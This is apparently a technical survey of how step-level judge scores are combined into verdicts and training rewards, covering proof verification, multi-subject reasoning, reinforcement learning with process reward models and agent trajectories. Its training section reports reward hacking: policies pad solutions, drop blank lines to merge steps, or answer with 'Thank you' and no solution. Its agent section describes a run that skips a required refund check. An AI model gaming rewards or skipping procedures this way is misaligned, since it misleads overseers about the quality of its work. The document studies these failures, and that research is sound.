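A check can also fail for reasons unrelated to the proof. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a proof-search system in which three models review each attempt. In one case, two models found real flaws and the third returned a software error, which the system stored as a rejection. The record therefore looked as if all three had found flaws. That attempt was wrong anyway, but the same error on a sound proof would cause a false fail under the any-failure rule. If 1% of calls fail this way, independently, a rule requiring seven checks to pass would reject 6.8% of sound proofs because of software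 errors alone. Repeating a failed call before recording a verdict would avoid most of these false rejections.

### A rough check of independence

If their errors were independent, seven checks that each accept 91.7% of sound proofs would all accept $0.917^7$, or 55%, of them. The progressive variant accepted 85%, about what two independent checks would give.

This comparison is rough. Each proof gets at most seven checks, and short proofs get fewer. Six of the seven cover only a half or a quarter of the proof and use a different prompt, so their false-alarm rate may be well below 8.3%. If false alarms are proportional to the amount of text checked, the seven checks are equivalent to three full readings, and independence predicts 77% instead of 55%. Mislabelled proofs also distort the result, because multiple checks flag the same real error in a proof labelled sound.

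The simple variant gives a cleaner test because it repeats one prompt a fixed number of times. On a 300-proof subset of IMO-GradingBench, a single check by GPT-5-mini accepted 92.3% of sound proofs. If twelve checks erred independently, all twelve would accept only 38% of sound proofs, and balanced F1 could be no higher than 0.55 even if they caught every faulty proof. The paper's cost measurements give a balanced F1 of 0.87 for twelve checks, and their scores for the other methods match those on this subset. A score of 0.87 requires accepting at least 77% of sound proofs. False alarms therefore cluster strongly in certain proofs, although some of those proofs may actually be faulty.

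Misses also cluster. A single check passes 34% of faulty proofs, so three independent checks would pass 4%, but the progressive variant passed 18%. The any-failure rule therefore rejected far fewer sound proofs than it would if the checks were independent, but it also missed many more faulty ones.

### Longer proofs and smaller checks

People labelled every step of the 200 model-written proofs in Hard2Verify, so the benchmark can test a judge on single steps as well as on whole proofs. Huang and colleagues scored only the verdict on the whole proof, while Barkallah and colleagues also scored the verdicts on single steps.

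The system applies the any-failure rule twice to reach a verdict on a whole proof. A run rejects the proof if it flags any step, and the system rejects the proof if any of up to eight runs rejects it. A sound proof with 20 steps must therefore pass as many as 160 step judgments.

To reduce the false alarms at the source, a model first rewrites the proof as short modules, each stating its own premises and conclusion. The judge then checks each module separately, taking the results that the module relies on as given. Because each module states its own premises, the amount of text per check doesn't grow with the length of the proof.

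With GPT-5.4 mini, the modular method and an ordinary step-by-step check both found around 90% of the faulty steps in Hard2Verify after eight runs, but the modular method flagged fewer sound steps. Its advantage was larger on a harder test made from 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that their authors had later corrected. There it also found considerably more of the errors. False alarms are harder to count on this test because a flag that matches no known error may point to an unknown one.

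Smaller checks may not account for all of the improvement, since the method also includes the calibrator, the model that reviews the flags before giving a verdict. Still, the comparison shows that a system can keep the any-failure rule across runs and reduce false alarms by changing the text each check covers.

### Reasoning in 14 subjects

In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared judges that score steps (PRMs) with judges that score whole solutions (ORMs). They trained a discriminative and a generative version of each. The discriminative version outputs a score directly. The generative version writes a critique and then answers yes or no, and its score is the probability of "yes", averaged over several critiques. Their main test set was MMLU-Pro, which has ten-choice questions in 14 subjects, including law, chemistry and history.

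Both PRMs in effect use the any-failure rule to accept or reject solutions. The discriminative PRM accepts a solution if its lowest step score is above 0.5. The generative PRM stops at the first step it labels wrong and outputs "no". A solution counts as sound if its final answer is correct.

On mathematics, the discriminative PRM did better overall than the discriminative ORM, in line with earlier work. On MMLU-Pro, the ORMs gave more accurate verdicts than the PRMs. In best-of-N tests on MMLU-Pro, the generative ORM did best overall, the two discriminative models were about equal, and the generative PRM came last. For best-of-N, Lee and colleagues tried the minimum, mean, product and last step as combining rules and found only marginal differences, with the minimum slightly ahead.

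They also sorted the MMLU-Pro solutions into eight groups by number of steps, from 1–2 up to 14–162. As solutions got longer, the F1 scores of both PRMs fell considerably relative to those of the ORMs. This is the most direct evidence here that step-by-step verdicts get worse with length. Comparing judges within a group is more informative than following one judge across groups, because longer solutions are more often wrong and F1 can change with the share of wrong solutions. We also can't tell from F1 whether the PRMs rejected more sound solutions or accepted more faulty ones.

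In the second test, Lee and colleagues measured how much best-of-N improved on a majority vote over the answers in each subject, and correlated this gain with the subject's average number of steps.

| Judge | Correlation of gain with length |
|---|---|
| Discriminative PRM | −0.058 |
| Generative PRM | −0.608 |
| Discriminative ORM | 0.316 |
| Generative ORM | 0.399 |

With 14 subjects, a correlation must be at least about 0.53 in absolute value to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Only the generative PRM's correlation meets that threshold. The discriminative PRM, which takes the minimum of explicit step scores, shows essentially no relation between gain and length. Subjects also differ in many ways besides length.

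Training on shorter solutions could also explain the generative PRM's decline. Lee and colleagues kept a critique for its training set only if the step verdicts agreed with the labels. Long solutions have more verdicts that can disagree, so this filter removed many of them. It left 94,156 critiques for the generative PRM and 171,780 for the generative ORM, and the PRM's training solutions were much shorter than the test solutions. The generative PRM tended to gain less in subjects where this length mismatch was larger, with a correlation of −0.625. The correlation between its gain and solution length is nearly the same, and data from 14 subjects can't separate the two explanations.

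Label quality may also affect the length results. The step labels for MMLU-Pro came from a language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. When Lee and colleagues deliberately flipped step labels in the mathematics training data, the discriminative PRM got much worse. The length results therefore combine the effects of the rule, the training data and the labels. Lowering the PRM's threshold for longer solutions, or applying several rules to the same step scores within each length group, would help isolate the effect of the rule.

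### What the theorem covers

Lee and colleagues support these results with a theorem that a PRM's error grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an ORM's error stays bounded. The PRM part of the theorem covers the product rule, but the experiments use the minimum.

Let $u_t$ be the true probability that step $t$ is correct, given that all earlier steps are, and let $\hat u_t$ be the PRM's estimate. The theorem compares the products of the two, so the error in the logarithm is a sum over steps:

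$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\log \hat u_t - \log u_t\right).$$

Each term has an average part and a random part. The theorem assumes that the random parts have an average variance of at least $\sigma^2$ per step. It also assumes that errors more than $k$ steps apart are uncorrelated, and that the covariance between closer errors is never below $-\rho$, which limits how much they can cancel. At most $kT$ pairs of steps are that close, and each pair counts twice in the variance of a sum, so

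$$E[\Delta^2] \ge (\sigma^2 - 2k\rho)\,T.$$

The last assumption is that $\sigma^2 > 2k\rho$, so the right-hand side is positive and grows with $T$.

This result is reasonable for the product and agrees with the earlier calculation that random variation in the log of the product grows as $\sqrt{T}$. If each log score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the product is typically off by a factor of about 1.17 after 10 steps and 1.65 after 100.

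The bound doesn't carry over to the minimum. The error in the log of the lowest score can't exceed the largest error on any single step:

$$\left|\min_t \log\hat u_t - \min_t \log u_t\right| \le \max_t \left|\log\hat u_t - \log u_t\right|.$$

With normal noise, the largest of $T$ errors grows only about as $\sqrt{2\ln T}$. The minimum rule can still cause more false fails as solutions get longer, especially if the judge sometimes gives a sound step a very low score. That follows from the false-alarm arithmetic rather than from this theorem.

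The ORM part depends even more on its assumptions. It assumes that an ORM's random error has a variance below some constant that doesn't depend on $T$, and the bound follows almost immediately. The proof doesn't show that reading 100 steps is as easy as reading 10. Barkallah and colleagues designed their method expecting the opposite, that models get worse at checking as the input gets longer. Lee and colleagues' experiments do suggest that ORMs hold up better on long solutions, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

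The log-error can grow without increasing the number of wrong verdicts. In best-of-N, an error that affects every candidate equally leaves the ranking unchanged. In accept-or-reject decisions, an error changes the verdict only if it moves the score across the threshold.

The theorem also assumes that if the final step is correct, all earlier steps were too. This excludes solutions that recover from a mistake. Lee and colleagues give such recoveries as the other reason PRMs do badly on long solutions.

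### A wrong step and a right answer

Lee and colleagues used ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions. People had marked the first wrong step in each solution. Of the solutions, 15.3% have at least one wrong step but a correct final answer.

They call these "aha" cases, after the moment when a model identifies its own mistake. But the labels show only that a step was wrong and the answer was right. In some of these solutions, the model may have corrected the error. In others, two mistakes may have cancelled out, or the error may not have affected the result.

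Lee and colleagues scored each verdict by whether the solution's final answer was correct, not by whether the judge found the first error. A judge that assessed every step correctly and rejected any solution with a wrong step would therefore give a false fail on all of the 15.3% that have a wrong step but a correct final answer. The benchmark's original standard counts those rejections as correct.

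The PRMs did particularly badly on these cases, and the larger PRM did worse than the smaller one. Lee and colleagues suggest that the larger model learned more thoroughly to treat everything after a wrong step as wrong. If so, getting better at its training task made it worse at the test task.

The ORMs did better, and the larger ones did best. But every solution in this subset has a correct answer, so a judge that accepted everything would get a perfect F1 score. The test therefore can't show whether an ORM followed a solution's recovery from an error or overlooked the error. In the mathematics experiments, Lee and colleagues also trained the ORMs to accept a solution only if every step was right, and by that standard an ORM that accepts one of these solutions has missed an error.

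The ORMs did use the intermediate steps, though. When Lee and colleagues replaced those steps with steps from other solutions and kept the final step, the ORMs' performance dropped sharply. It dropped more for the larger models, so they seem to have relied more on the reasoning.

### The same verdicts under two standards

The proof experiments and the 14-subject experiments differ in their judges, tasks and number of checks, so neither result refutes the other. The any-failure rule helped Huang and colleagues because a single check missed about a third of faulty proofs and rejected few sound ones, and because a proof with any serious flaw counted as faulty. Where only the final answer counts, better step judgments can't remove all of the rule's false fails, because catching a real error in a solution with the right answer adds one.

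To see how large this effect can be, suppose that out of 100 solutions, 60 are flawless, 25 have a flaw and a wrong answer, and 15 have a flaw and a right answer, which is close to the share in ProcessBench. Assume also that GPT-5-mini accepts flawless solutions and rejects flawed ones at the rates measured on IMO-GradingBench, whether or not the answer is right.

| What makes a solution sound | Wrong verdicts, single check | Wrong verdicts, progressive |
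|---|---|---|
| Every step is right | 18.5 | 16.4 |
| The final answer is right | 23.4 | 25.8 |

The judge gives the same verdicts in both rows, but the progressive variant reduces errors under the first standard and increases them under the second. With 60 flawless solutions, the variant would reduce errors under the answer standard only if at most 7 of the other 40 had right answers.

Instructions and training labels can move a judge towards one standard or the other even when the combining rule stays the same. Huang and colleagues told their judge to accept small algebraic slips that the proof later corrects. Lee and colleagues trained their PRMs only on steps up to the first error, so the models had no labelled examples of a solution recovering from a mistake. A step judge that ignored repaired mistakes would reject fewer of the 15 flawed solutions with right answers, but it would still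 reject those that reached the answer by luck.

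## Training experiments: what happens when a rule becomes the objective

The tests so far applied the rules to finished trajectories. In training, the scores also shape what a model writes next. Reinforcement learning rewards the trajectories produced by the model in training, called the *policy*, and makes the choices that earned high rewards more likely. If the reward is a combined step score, training favours anything that raises the score, including changes that don't improve the work. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

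Rules for combining scores are also useful for training judges. If only whole training trajectories are labeled, a rule must connect the judge's step scores to each trajectory's label.

### Adding steps and leaving them out

Suppose a solution has four steps scored 0.90 and a faulty step scored 0.20. The table shows what happens if the policy adds 15 restatements of the problem, each scored 0.98, or leaves out the faulty step.

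| Version | Sum | Mean | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.80 | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 15 restatements added | 18.50 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Faulty step left out | 3.60 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.90 |

If the other scores stay the same, adding a step raises the sum if the step's score is positive, and raises the mean if its score is above the current mean. It cannot raise the minimum, or the product when all scores are between 0 and 1. A policy trained to maximize the mean can therefore learn to dilute low scores by lengthening its trajectories with higher-scoring steps.

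Padding a solution with extra steps doesn't raise the minimum, but leaving out a step can, just as omitting a step raised the product in StrictPRMBench.

### The minimum as a training signal

In standard reinforcement learning, the credit for a step, called its *return*, is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end, often with later rewards discounted. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replace this sum with a minimum. Let $r_1, \dots, r_n$ be the PRM's step rewards and $w$ the position of the lowest. The return of step $t$ is then

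$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w, \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w. \end{cases}$$

Under the minimum rule, the steps up to the worst one all receive its score because they led to it. Later steps receive nothing because they don't affect the minimum.

The method, called PURE, doesn't need new code for computing returns. It rescales each reward and then adds up the rescaled rewards as usual:

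$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-r_j/\tau}}\; r_i .$$

As the temperature $\tau$ approaches zero, the worst step keeps its full reward and all others drop to zero, which gives exactly the return above. The main experiments used $\tau = 0.1$, where a step scoring 0.1 above the worst gets 37% of the worst step's weight, and a step scoring 0.5 above it gets less than 1%.

In a blog post on the same method, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) say they didn't use the product because it approaches zero when there are many steps and can't handle negative rewards. For example, if two bad steps scored −0.7 and −0.5, their product would be a positive 0.35.

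The next table shows a nine-step solution from one of the training runs. The first three steps plan the work and the other six carry it out. Cheng and colleagues give the returns for the sum and for $\tau = 1$, and the returns for the strict minimum follow from its definition.

| Step | PRM score | Return, sum | Return, rescaled with τ = 1 | Return, strict minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 | −0.70 |
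| 2 | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 | −0.70 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.70 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 | −0.70 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 | −0.70 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 | 0 |

Under the sum, only the planning steps have positive returns, so training makes them more likely and makes all six solution steps less likely, even steps 4 and 6, which the PRM scored highly. A policy trained this way can learn to plan without solving anything. In one response to a trigonometry problem, the policy listed seven steps of identities to apply and never calculated a value.

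### Sum against minimum

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 MATH problems, with rewards from a process reward model (PRM) trained on the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues released. When they summed the step rewards, training collapsed at update 25, whether the PRM supplied the only reward or the policy was also rewarded for right answers on a tenth of the problems. By update 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had dropped from 39.5% before training to about 30%.

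With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates. The best saved model reached 49.3% with PRM rewards alone, compared with 48.3% for a model rewarded only for right answers on all the problems. On MATH problems, the runs with PRM rewards reached the same accuracy in about 30% of the updates.

The minimum clearly worked better in this setup, but switching from the sum to the minimum both changes which steps get credit and shrinks the returns. In the example above, the largest return is 2.54 under the sum and 0.70 in magnitude under the strict minimum, and returns under the sum can keep growing with the number of steps. A run with the sum scaled down to the same range would show how much of the collapse came from oversized updates.

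The minimum rule didn't prevent gaming either. Around update 270 of the run that used only PRM rewards, the combined reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The policy had learned to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it can't detect that no solution will follow, and a polite phrase contains no mathematical error. The policy gamed the reward by omitting the solution in every run that relied on the PRM alone.

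Rewarding right answers on a tenth of the problems prevented this and raised the best average to 53.3%. Most of that gain came from AMC23, a benchmark of only 40 problems, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The average on the other four benchmarks rose only from 45.4% to 46.0%. Two other base models gained 2 and 3 points on average.

A policy can also change what counts as a step. The system split solutions at blank lines, and one way of calculating the average reward used as a baseline penalised solutions with more steps. The policy learned to leave out the blank lines, so the PRM gave the whole solution a single score. Averaging over tokens instead of steps removed the incentive.

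The minimum doesn't reward padding, and it penalises padding only when an extra step scores lower than the worst existing one. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the PRM rewards in a run that also rewarded right answers, the policy began to write long, repetitive solutions that still passed the answer check, and the PRM had not learned to penalise repetition. Training collapsed within five updates.

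### Mean against minimum

In *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) compared the minimum with the mean on medical multiple-choice questions. They trained models on the test questions themselves, without using the correct answers. An earlier method rewards a response for matching the majority answer among the model's own samples, but with only four or five options, wrong responses often agree with each other. Their method, PROSE, instead scores each step with a medical PRM and rewards a response with its lowest step score, or zero if it has no readable answer. The zero prevents one form of omission, in which a response could earn a high reward for sound reasoning that never reaches an answer.

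In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B was trained on five-option MedQA questions, once with each rule. With the mean, the reward approached 1.0, but accuracy ended 0.9 points below that of the untrained model. With the minimum, the reward levelled off at about 0.73–0.75 and accuracy rose 8.5 points. This is direct evidence that a policy can game the mean, although it comes from a single model and dataset.

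Fan and colleagues attribute the failure to padding, but padding alone can't easily explain a reward so close to 1.0. A response with one step at 0.20 needs at least 40 steps to reach a mean of 0.98, even if every other step scores 1. The training setup capped responses at 2,048 tokens, so those steps could average at most about 51 tokens each. The policy may also have learned to avoid steps that the PRM scored low, or to phrase weak steps in ways that the PRM overrated. Comparing the number of steps and their scores before and after training would help separate these explanations.

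Training with the minimum also did better than using the same PRM to choose among 16 samples, except with the smallest model. For Llama-3.1-8B, a majority vote over 16 samples from the trained model averaged 74.9% accuracy across four datasets, against 70.0% for the best selection method. For the smallest model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, selection did better, with 63.3% against 61.4%. A weak model may occasionally produce a good response that a PRM can pick out, but be unable to learn to produce such responses reliably.

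### What the minimum discards

In a ten-step solution, the strict minimum uses one score and ignores nine. Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, object that this loses much of the PRM's information, especially the high scores. Their method cuts a response into segments, scores each with a PRM and keeps every score. The training signal for token $t$ is

$$A_t = \frac{r_{\text{seg}(t)} - 0.5}{0.289} + (R - \bar R),$$

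where $r_{\text{seg}(t)}$ is the score of the segment containing the token, $R$ is the reward for the final answer and $\bar R$ is the average answer reward among responses to the same problem. The constants 0.5 and 0.289 are the mean and standard deviation of a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. A right answer raises the signal for every token, while the segment scores preserve the differences between good and bad parts.

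The table gives accuracy on 500 MATH problems for two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math.

| Training signal | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61.2% | 69.8% |
| Answer plus mean step score | 64.0% | 71.0% |
| PURE (minimum) | 64.2% | 71.4% |
| PRPO | 64.4% | 72.0% |
| PRPO plus mean step score | 66.0% | 70.6% |

PRPO beats PURE by one problem with the smaller model and three with the larger. With the mean step score added, PRPO beats PURE by nine problems with the smaller model but trails it by four with the larger. Ding and colleagues also measured how often the 7B models solved competition problems at least once in 8 to 128 attempts. On all three competition sets, PURE's average falls between those of the two PRPO versions.

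The answer rewards differed too. PURE used 0 and 1, while the other methods used −1 and 1 with a penalty for responses over 1,024 tokens. These results therefore don't show that discarding those scores lowered PURE's accuracy by much.

If they did, a softer minimum that gives the other scores some weight should do better than a nearly strict one. When Cheng and colleagues varied PURE's temperature, average accuracy was 45.6% at $\tau = 0.1$ and 42.8% at both 0.01 and 1.0. That would support the objection, but the 0.1 results on all five benchmarks match those of a supposedly different run. The paper describes one run as using answer rewards and the other as using only the PRM, so one of the labels is probably wrong.

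The mean didn't cause a collapse on MATH, perhaps because the answer reward and the length penalty reduced the benefit of gaming. Ding and colleagues also stopped training early. But on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem competition, adding the mean step score lowered the average solve rate from 53.3% to 38.0%.

Keeping all the scores is also risky. When Ding and colleagues trained a 7B model on segment scores alone, its responses became short, meaningless strings. They suggest that low scores early in a response make the whole continuation less likely, and that one good later step can't make up for this. They also say that using the minimum solves this problem, but in PURE's own experiments it only delayed the problem.

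How the system cut responses into segments mattered far more than the choice between PURE and PRPO. PRPO normally cuts at up to five points where the policy is most uncertain about the next token. With the 1.5B model, this method scored 64.4% on MATH, while segments of equal length scored 29.8% and random cuts scored 2.4%. A badly placed cut can put sound and faulty reasoning in the same segment, so both receive the same score.

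### Training a judge without step labels

Step labels are expensive, so some researchers train judges with *multiple-instance learning*. Each collection of items has one label, which is positive if at least one item is positive, and the model learns to classify the items from these labels alone. For a judge, the collection is a trajectory and "positive" means faulty, so this method again assumes that one faulty step makes the whole trajectory faulty.

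The judge gives each step a fault probability $q_t$, and a *pooling function* combines these into a fault probability $Q$ for the trajectory. Training then adjusts the judge to bring $Q$ closer to the trajectory's label. Two common choices are

$$Q_{\max} = \max_t q_t, \qquad Q_{\text{noisy-or}} = 1-\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-q_t).$$

If $s_t = 1-q_t$ is the probability that a step is sound, then

$$Q_{\max} = 1-\min_t s_t, \qquad Q_{\text{noisy-or}} = 1-\prod_{t=1}^{T}s_t .$$

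So maximum pooling is the minimum rule applied to faults instead of soundness, and noisy-or is the product rule.

*Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning* (Wang, Li and Metze, 2018) tested both functions on audio, where the items are short frames of a recording. In the speech test, the training labels listed the speech sounds in each recording but not their timing or order. The maximum-pooling system learned to locate the sounds with an error rate of 40.7%, while the noisy-or system had an error rate of 91.5% and predicted almost nothing.

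Noisy-or failed because many tiny probabilities can add up to a confident verdict. One sound had a probability of about 0.02 in each of 130 frames, which gives

$$1-(1-0.02)^{130} \approx 0.93.$$

The prediction for the recording then almost matched its label, so training did little to raise the probability of any frame. Noisy-or also penalised false alarms too heavily, because it treated one mistake spread over seven neighbouring frames as seven independent mistakes.

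In a second test, the systems had to detect events such as train horns. Both rules were about equally good at deciding whether a recording contained an event, with F1 scores of 50.1 for the maximum and 49.6 for noisy-or. Noisy-or was worse at finding when the event occurred, even with thresholds tuned on the test data. Accurate verdicts on whole recordings therefore didn't guarantee useful scores for their parts.

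### Between the maximum and the mean

Maximum pooling failed in a different way on mathematical reasoning. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge using only whether each solution's final answer was right. The judge scored the correctness of each prefix (the solution up to that step). Because the last prefix is the whole solution, a judge can satisfy the training objective by scoring that prefix accurately and ignoring the rest. With maximum pooling, the judge did this, in effect turning from a PRM into an ORM. In solutions with wrong answers, the fault probability stayed near zero until the final step and then jumped.

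Their alternative, *softmax-weighted pooling*, takes a weighted average that gives more weight to higher fault probabilities:

$$Q = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t q_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{q_t/\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{T}e^{q_j/\alpha}} .$$

PURE combines its rewards the same way, apart from the sign. The temperature $\alpha$ sets where the rule falls between the maximum and the mean. The results below are for prefixes with fault probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9.

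| Temperature | Weight on the last prefix | Pooled fault probability |
|---|---|---|
| α → 0 (maximum) | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| α = 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| α = 1 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| α → ∞ (mean) | 0.25 | 0.30 |

A low temperature concentrates training on the prefix that already looks worst, so other faulty prefixes get little signal. A high temperature spreads the signal across more prefixes, so the judge may learn to flag sound prefixes that appear in faulty solutions. Jia and colleagues saw this tradeoff on ProcessBench. Raising $\alpha$ improved F1 on olympiad-level problems, where errors are common, and lowered it on GSM8K, where they are rarer.

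They also prove that with a small enough $\alpha$, the judge that labels every prefix correctly has the lowest expected loss. This requires that sound prefixes not be too much more common in faulty solutions than in sound ones. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find this judge. A small $\alpha$ also makes training harder, because the effect of one prefix's score on the pooled score is

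$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial q_i} = \frac{w_i}{\alpha}\,(\alpha + q_i - Q).$$

This is negative when $q_i$ is more than $\alpha$ below $Q$. With $\alpha = 0.2$ in the example above, training on a faulty solution would lower the first three fault probabilities, even if the error was in step 1. Jia and colleagues avoid this by treating the weights as constants when they update the judge. This change raised average F1 on ProcessBench from 62.5 to 64.3.

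That test used 30,000 solutions, half of them faulty, from the dataset of Lightman and colleagues, with the human step labels reduced to one label per solution. A temperature of 0.2 gave the best results, beating the plain mean and three other pooling methods and coming close to a judge trained on the step labels themselves. The method also tolerated some wrong labels, as average F1 fell only to 62.0 when 20% of the solutions labelled sound contained errors.

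The best temperature was 0.03 on reasoning in 14 subjects and 1.0 in the main experiments, which used labels based on final answers. At $\alpha = 1$, the largest weight can be at most 2.7 times the smallest, so the rule is much closer to the mean than the name "weakest link" suggests.

### From the training rule to the verdict

The best rule for training may not be the best rule for judging finished trajectories. During training, the policy adapts to the rule over thousands of examples, so it matters how easily the rule can be gamed. A rule that is easy to game may still rank finished trajectories well, because they are already fixed. With the minimum rule, a single false alarm can also lower the score of a whole trajectory. This matters less in training, where other examples can outweigh the error, than in an accept-or-reject decision.

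Jia and colleagues train with softmax-weighted pooling, but for best-of-N they multiply the judge's step scores. The judge picked right answers 55.2% of the time on average, compared with 54.2% for the next-best PRM. They did not report the same test with other combining rules, so these results don't show whether the product was the best choice.

Their ProcessBench results also show how the judge performs under the any-failure rule, because a sound solution counts as correctly judged only if the judge flags none of its steps. The table compares this judge with one trained on the same solutions using Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo step labels.

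| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False fails, softmax-weighted pooling | 8.3% | 9.4% | 13.9% | 15.4% |
| False fails, Monte Carlo labels | 2.6% | 3.7% | 6.2% | 8.7% |
| First error located, softmax-weighted pooling | 51.2% | 33.4% | 15.4% | 11.3% |
| First error located, Monte Carlo labels | 42.5% | 18.5% | 6.8% | 4.2% |

The judge trained with softmax-weighted pooling found more of the errors on every set, but it rejected sound solutions more often. The false-pass rates are unknown because these figures don't count rejections for the wrong reason.

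## Agent trajectories: step scores in tool use, software and computer tasks

An agent's trajectory differs from a written solution in several ways. After each action the environment responds, perhaps with search results, an error message or a new screenshot, which the agent uses to choose its next action. Agents often have to act before they know how the environment works, so some actions fail even though trying them was reasonable. A web page may be down, or a data file's column names may differ from the ones the agent guessed. Duan and colleagues found that agents repair many of these failures in browser and desktop tasks. But some actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, have effects that no later step can undo.

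### Whether the task was done and whether anything forbidden was done

A verdict on an agent can concern whether it completed the task or whether it did anything forbidden on the way. *trajectory-judge* gives an example from a simulated customer-support desk, where the procedure requires an eligibility check before any refund. If an agent skips the check and refunds the right amount to an eligible customer, the payment and final reply match those of a correct run, but the agent has broken the procedure.

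Task completion depends on the final state, so mistakes that the agent repaired shouldn't count. The best evidence is usually a direct test of that state. Among the rules for combining step scores, using only the last step's score fits best, if the judge considers the whole run when scoring that step. The minimum and any-failure rules fit only if the judge is told to excuse repaired mistakes. The mean measures how much of the work was good, which is related to completion but distinct from it.

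Direct tests are sometimes wrong too. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared scripted checks of computer tasks with a model judge's verdicts on about 1,000 runs. The results differed on 71 runs. A person who re-examined those runs without knowing which verdict came from the script and which from the judge agreed with the judge on 48. Some runs that a judge seems to have failed wrongly are therefore runs that the script should not have passed.

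The any-failure rule is right for forbidden conduct, because good steps don't cancel a violation. But it should apply only to judgments about violations. If a step score also reflects wasted effort and wrong guesses, the rule will reject clumsy but harmless runs.

Judging violations separately also leaves fewer chances for a false alarm. Suppose only 5 of an agent's 50 actions could move money, delete data or send a message. If the judge has a 1% false-alarm rate per action and its errors are independent, the any-failure rule rejects 4.9% of sound runs when the judge checks only those five actions and 39.5% when it checks all 50. The run should then pass only if it passes both the completion test and the conduct test.

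A missing action is harder to handle than a forbidden one, because a list of step scores has no entry for something the agent never did. One fault type in *trajectory-judge* is a run that stops too early. When the judge had to name the faulty step in these runs, 34 of its verdicts gave a step number outside the run. To catch an omission, a step-by-step system must either count it against a later action, such as a refund issued without a prior check, or judge the run as a whole.

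Some conduct rules can be written as code, which avoids random false alarms. The same support desk has a checker that fails a run if it breaks any of eight coded rules. The checker caught every fault of four types and none of the other two, and it raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs. A rule requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls would have caught one of the missed types, again without false alarms on those runs. But the correct runs all followed one script, and when a language model operated the desk, the sequence rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the original checker had passed. A coded rule can therefore produce many false fails if it forbids acceptable ways of doing the task.

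### Faulty steps in successful runs

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 runs by five models on 200 tasks, and people labelled all 8,509 steps. The tasks come from four existing benchmarks: HotpotQA, GAIA (research questions that require web tools), BFCL (multi-turn function calling) and τ²-Bench (customer-service conversations).

Each step receives one of three labels. A step that is correct and advances the task gets +1, which includes finding and correcting an earlier error. A reasonable step with little effect, such as a request to a valid web address that returns an error, gets 0. An incorrect or harmful step gets −1. After an error, every later step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the error or moves to an unrelated part of the task.

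Two people labelled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of the steps. They could see labels suggested by three language models, which might have influenced them. When a separate group relabelled 100 runs without the suggestions, its labels matched the original ones on 84.1% of steps.

| | HotpotQA | GAIA | BFCL | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps, successful runs | 2.7 | 4.0 | 11.5 | 12.6 |
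| Average steps, failed runs | 5.2 | 7.8 | 9.6 | 15.8 |
| Steps labelled −1, successful runs | 14.0% | 12.4% | 3.8% | 8.0% |
| Steps labelled −1, failed runs | 64.6% | 62.6% | 31.9% | 48.0% |

Successful runs contain faulty steps on all four benchmarks. If the percentages pool all steps, successful runs average about 0.4 faulty steps on HotpotQA and 1.0 on τ²-Bench. Even a judge that matched the human labels exactly would reject some of these runs under the any-failure rule. Given the average for each benchmark, it would reject at most 38% of successful runs on HotpotQA, 50% on GAIA and 44% on BFCL. The true shares are probably lower, because faulty steps tend to occur together in the same run.

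In failed runs, a third to two thirds of the steps are faulty, partly because the labelling rule turns one uncorrected error into a series of −1 labels. This high share favours the mean. On τ²-Bench, first errors tend to come late, often when the agent breaks a policy or misreads a new request, so fewer steps remain to lower the mean.

### How well judges label agent steps

Fan and colleagues tested 20 models as judges. Each judge read a whole run and labelled every step. Step accuracy is the share of all steps that the judge labels correctly. First-error accuracy is the share of runs in which the judge finds the first −1 step, or correctly reports that there is none. The table shows ten of the judges.

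| Judge | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, thinking | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 78.3% | 55.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5, thinking | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 72.8% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 63.2% | 46.0% |
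| LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct | 54.4% | 42.1% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | 35.3% | 37.5% |

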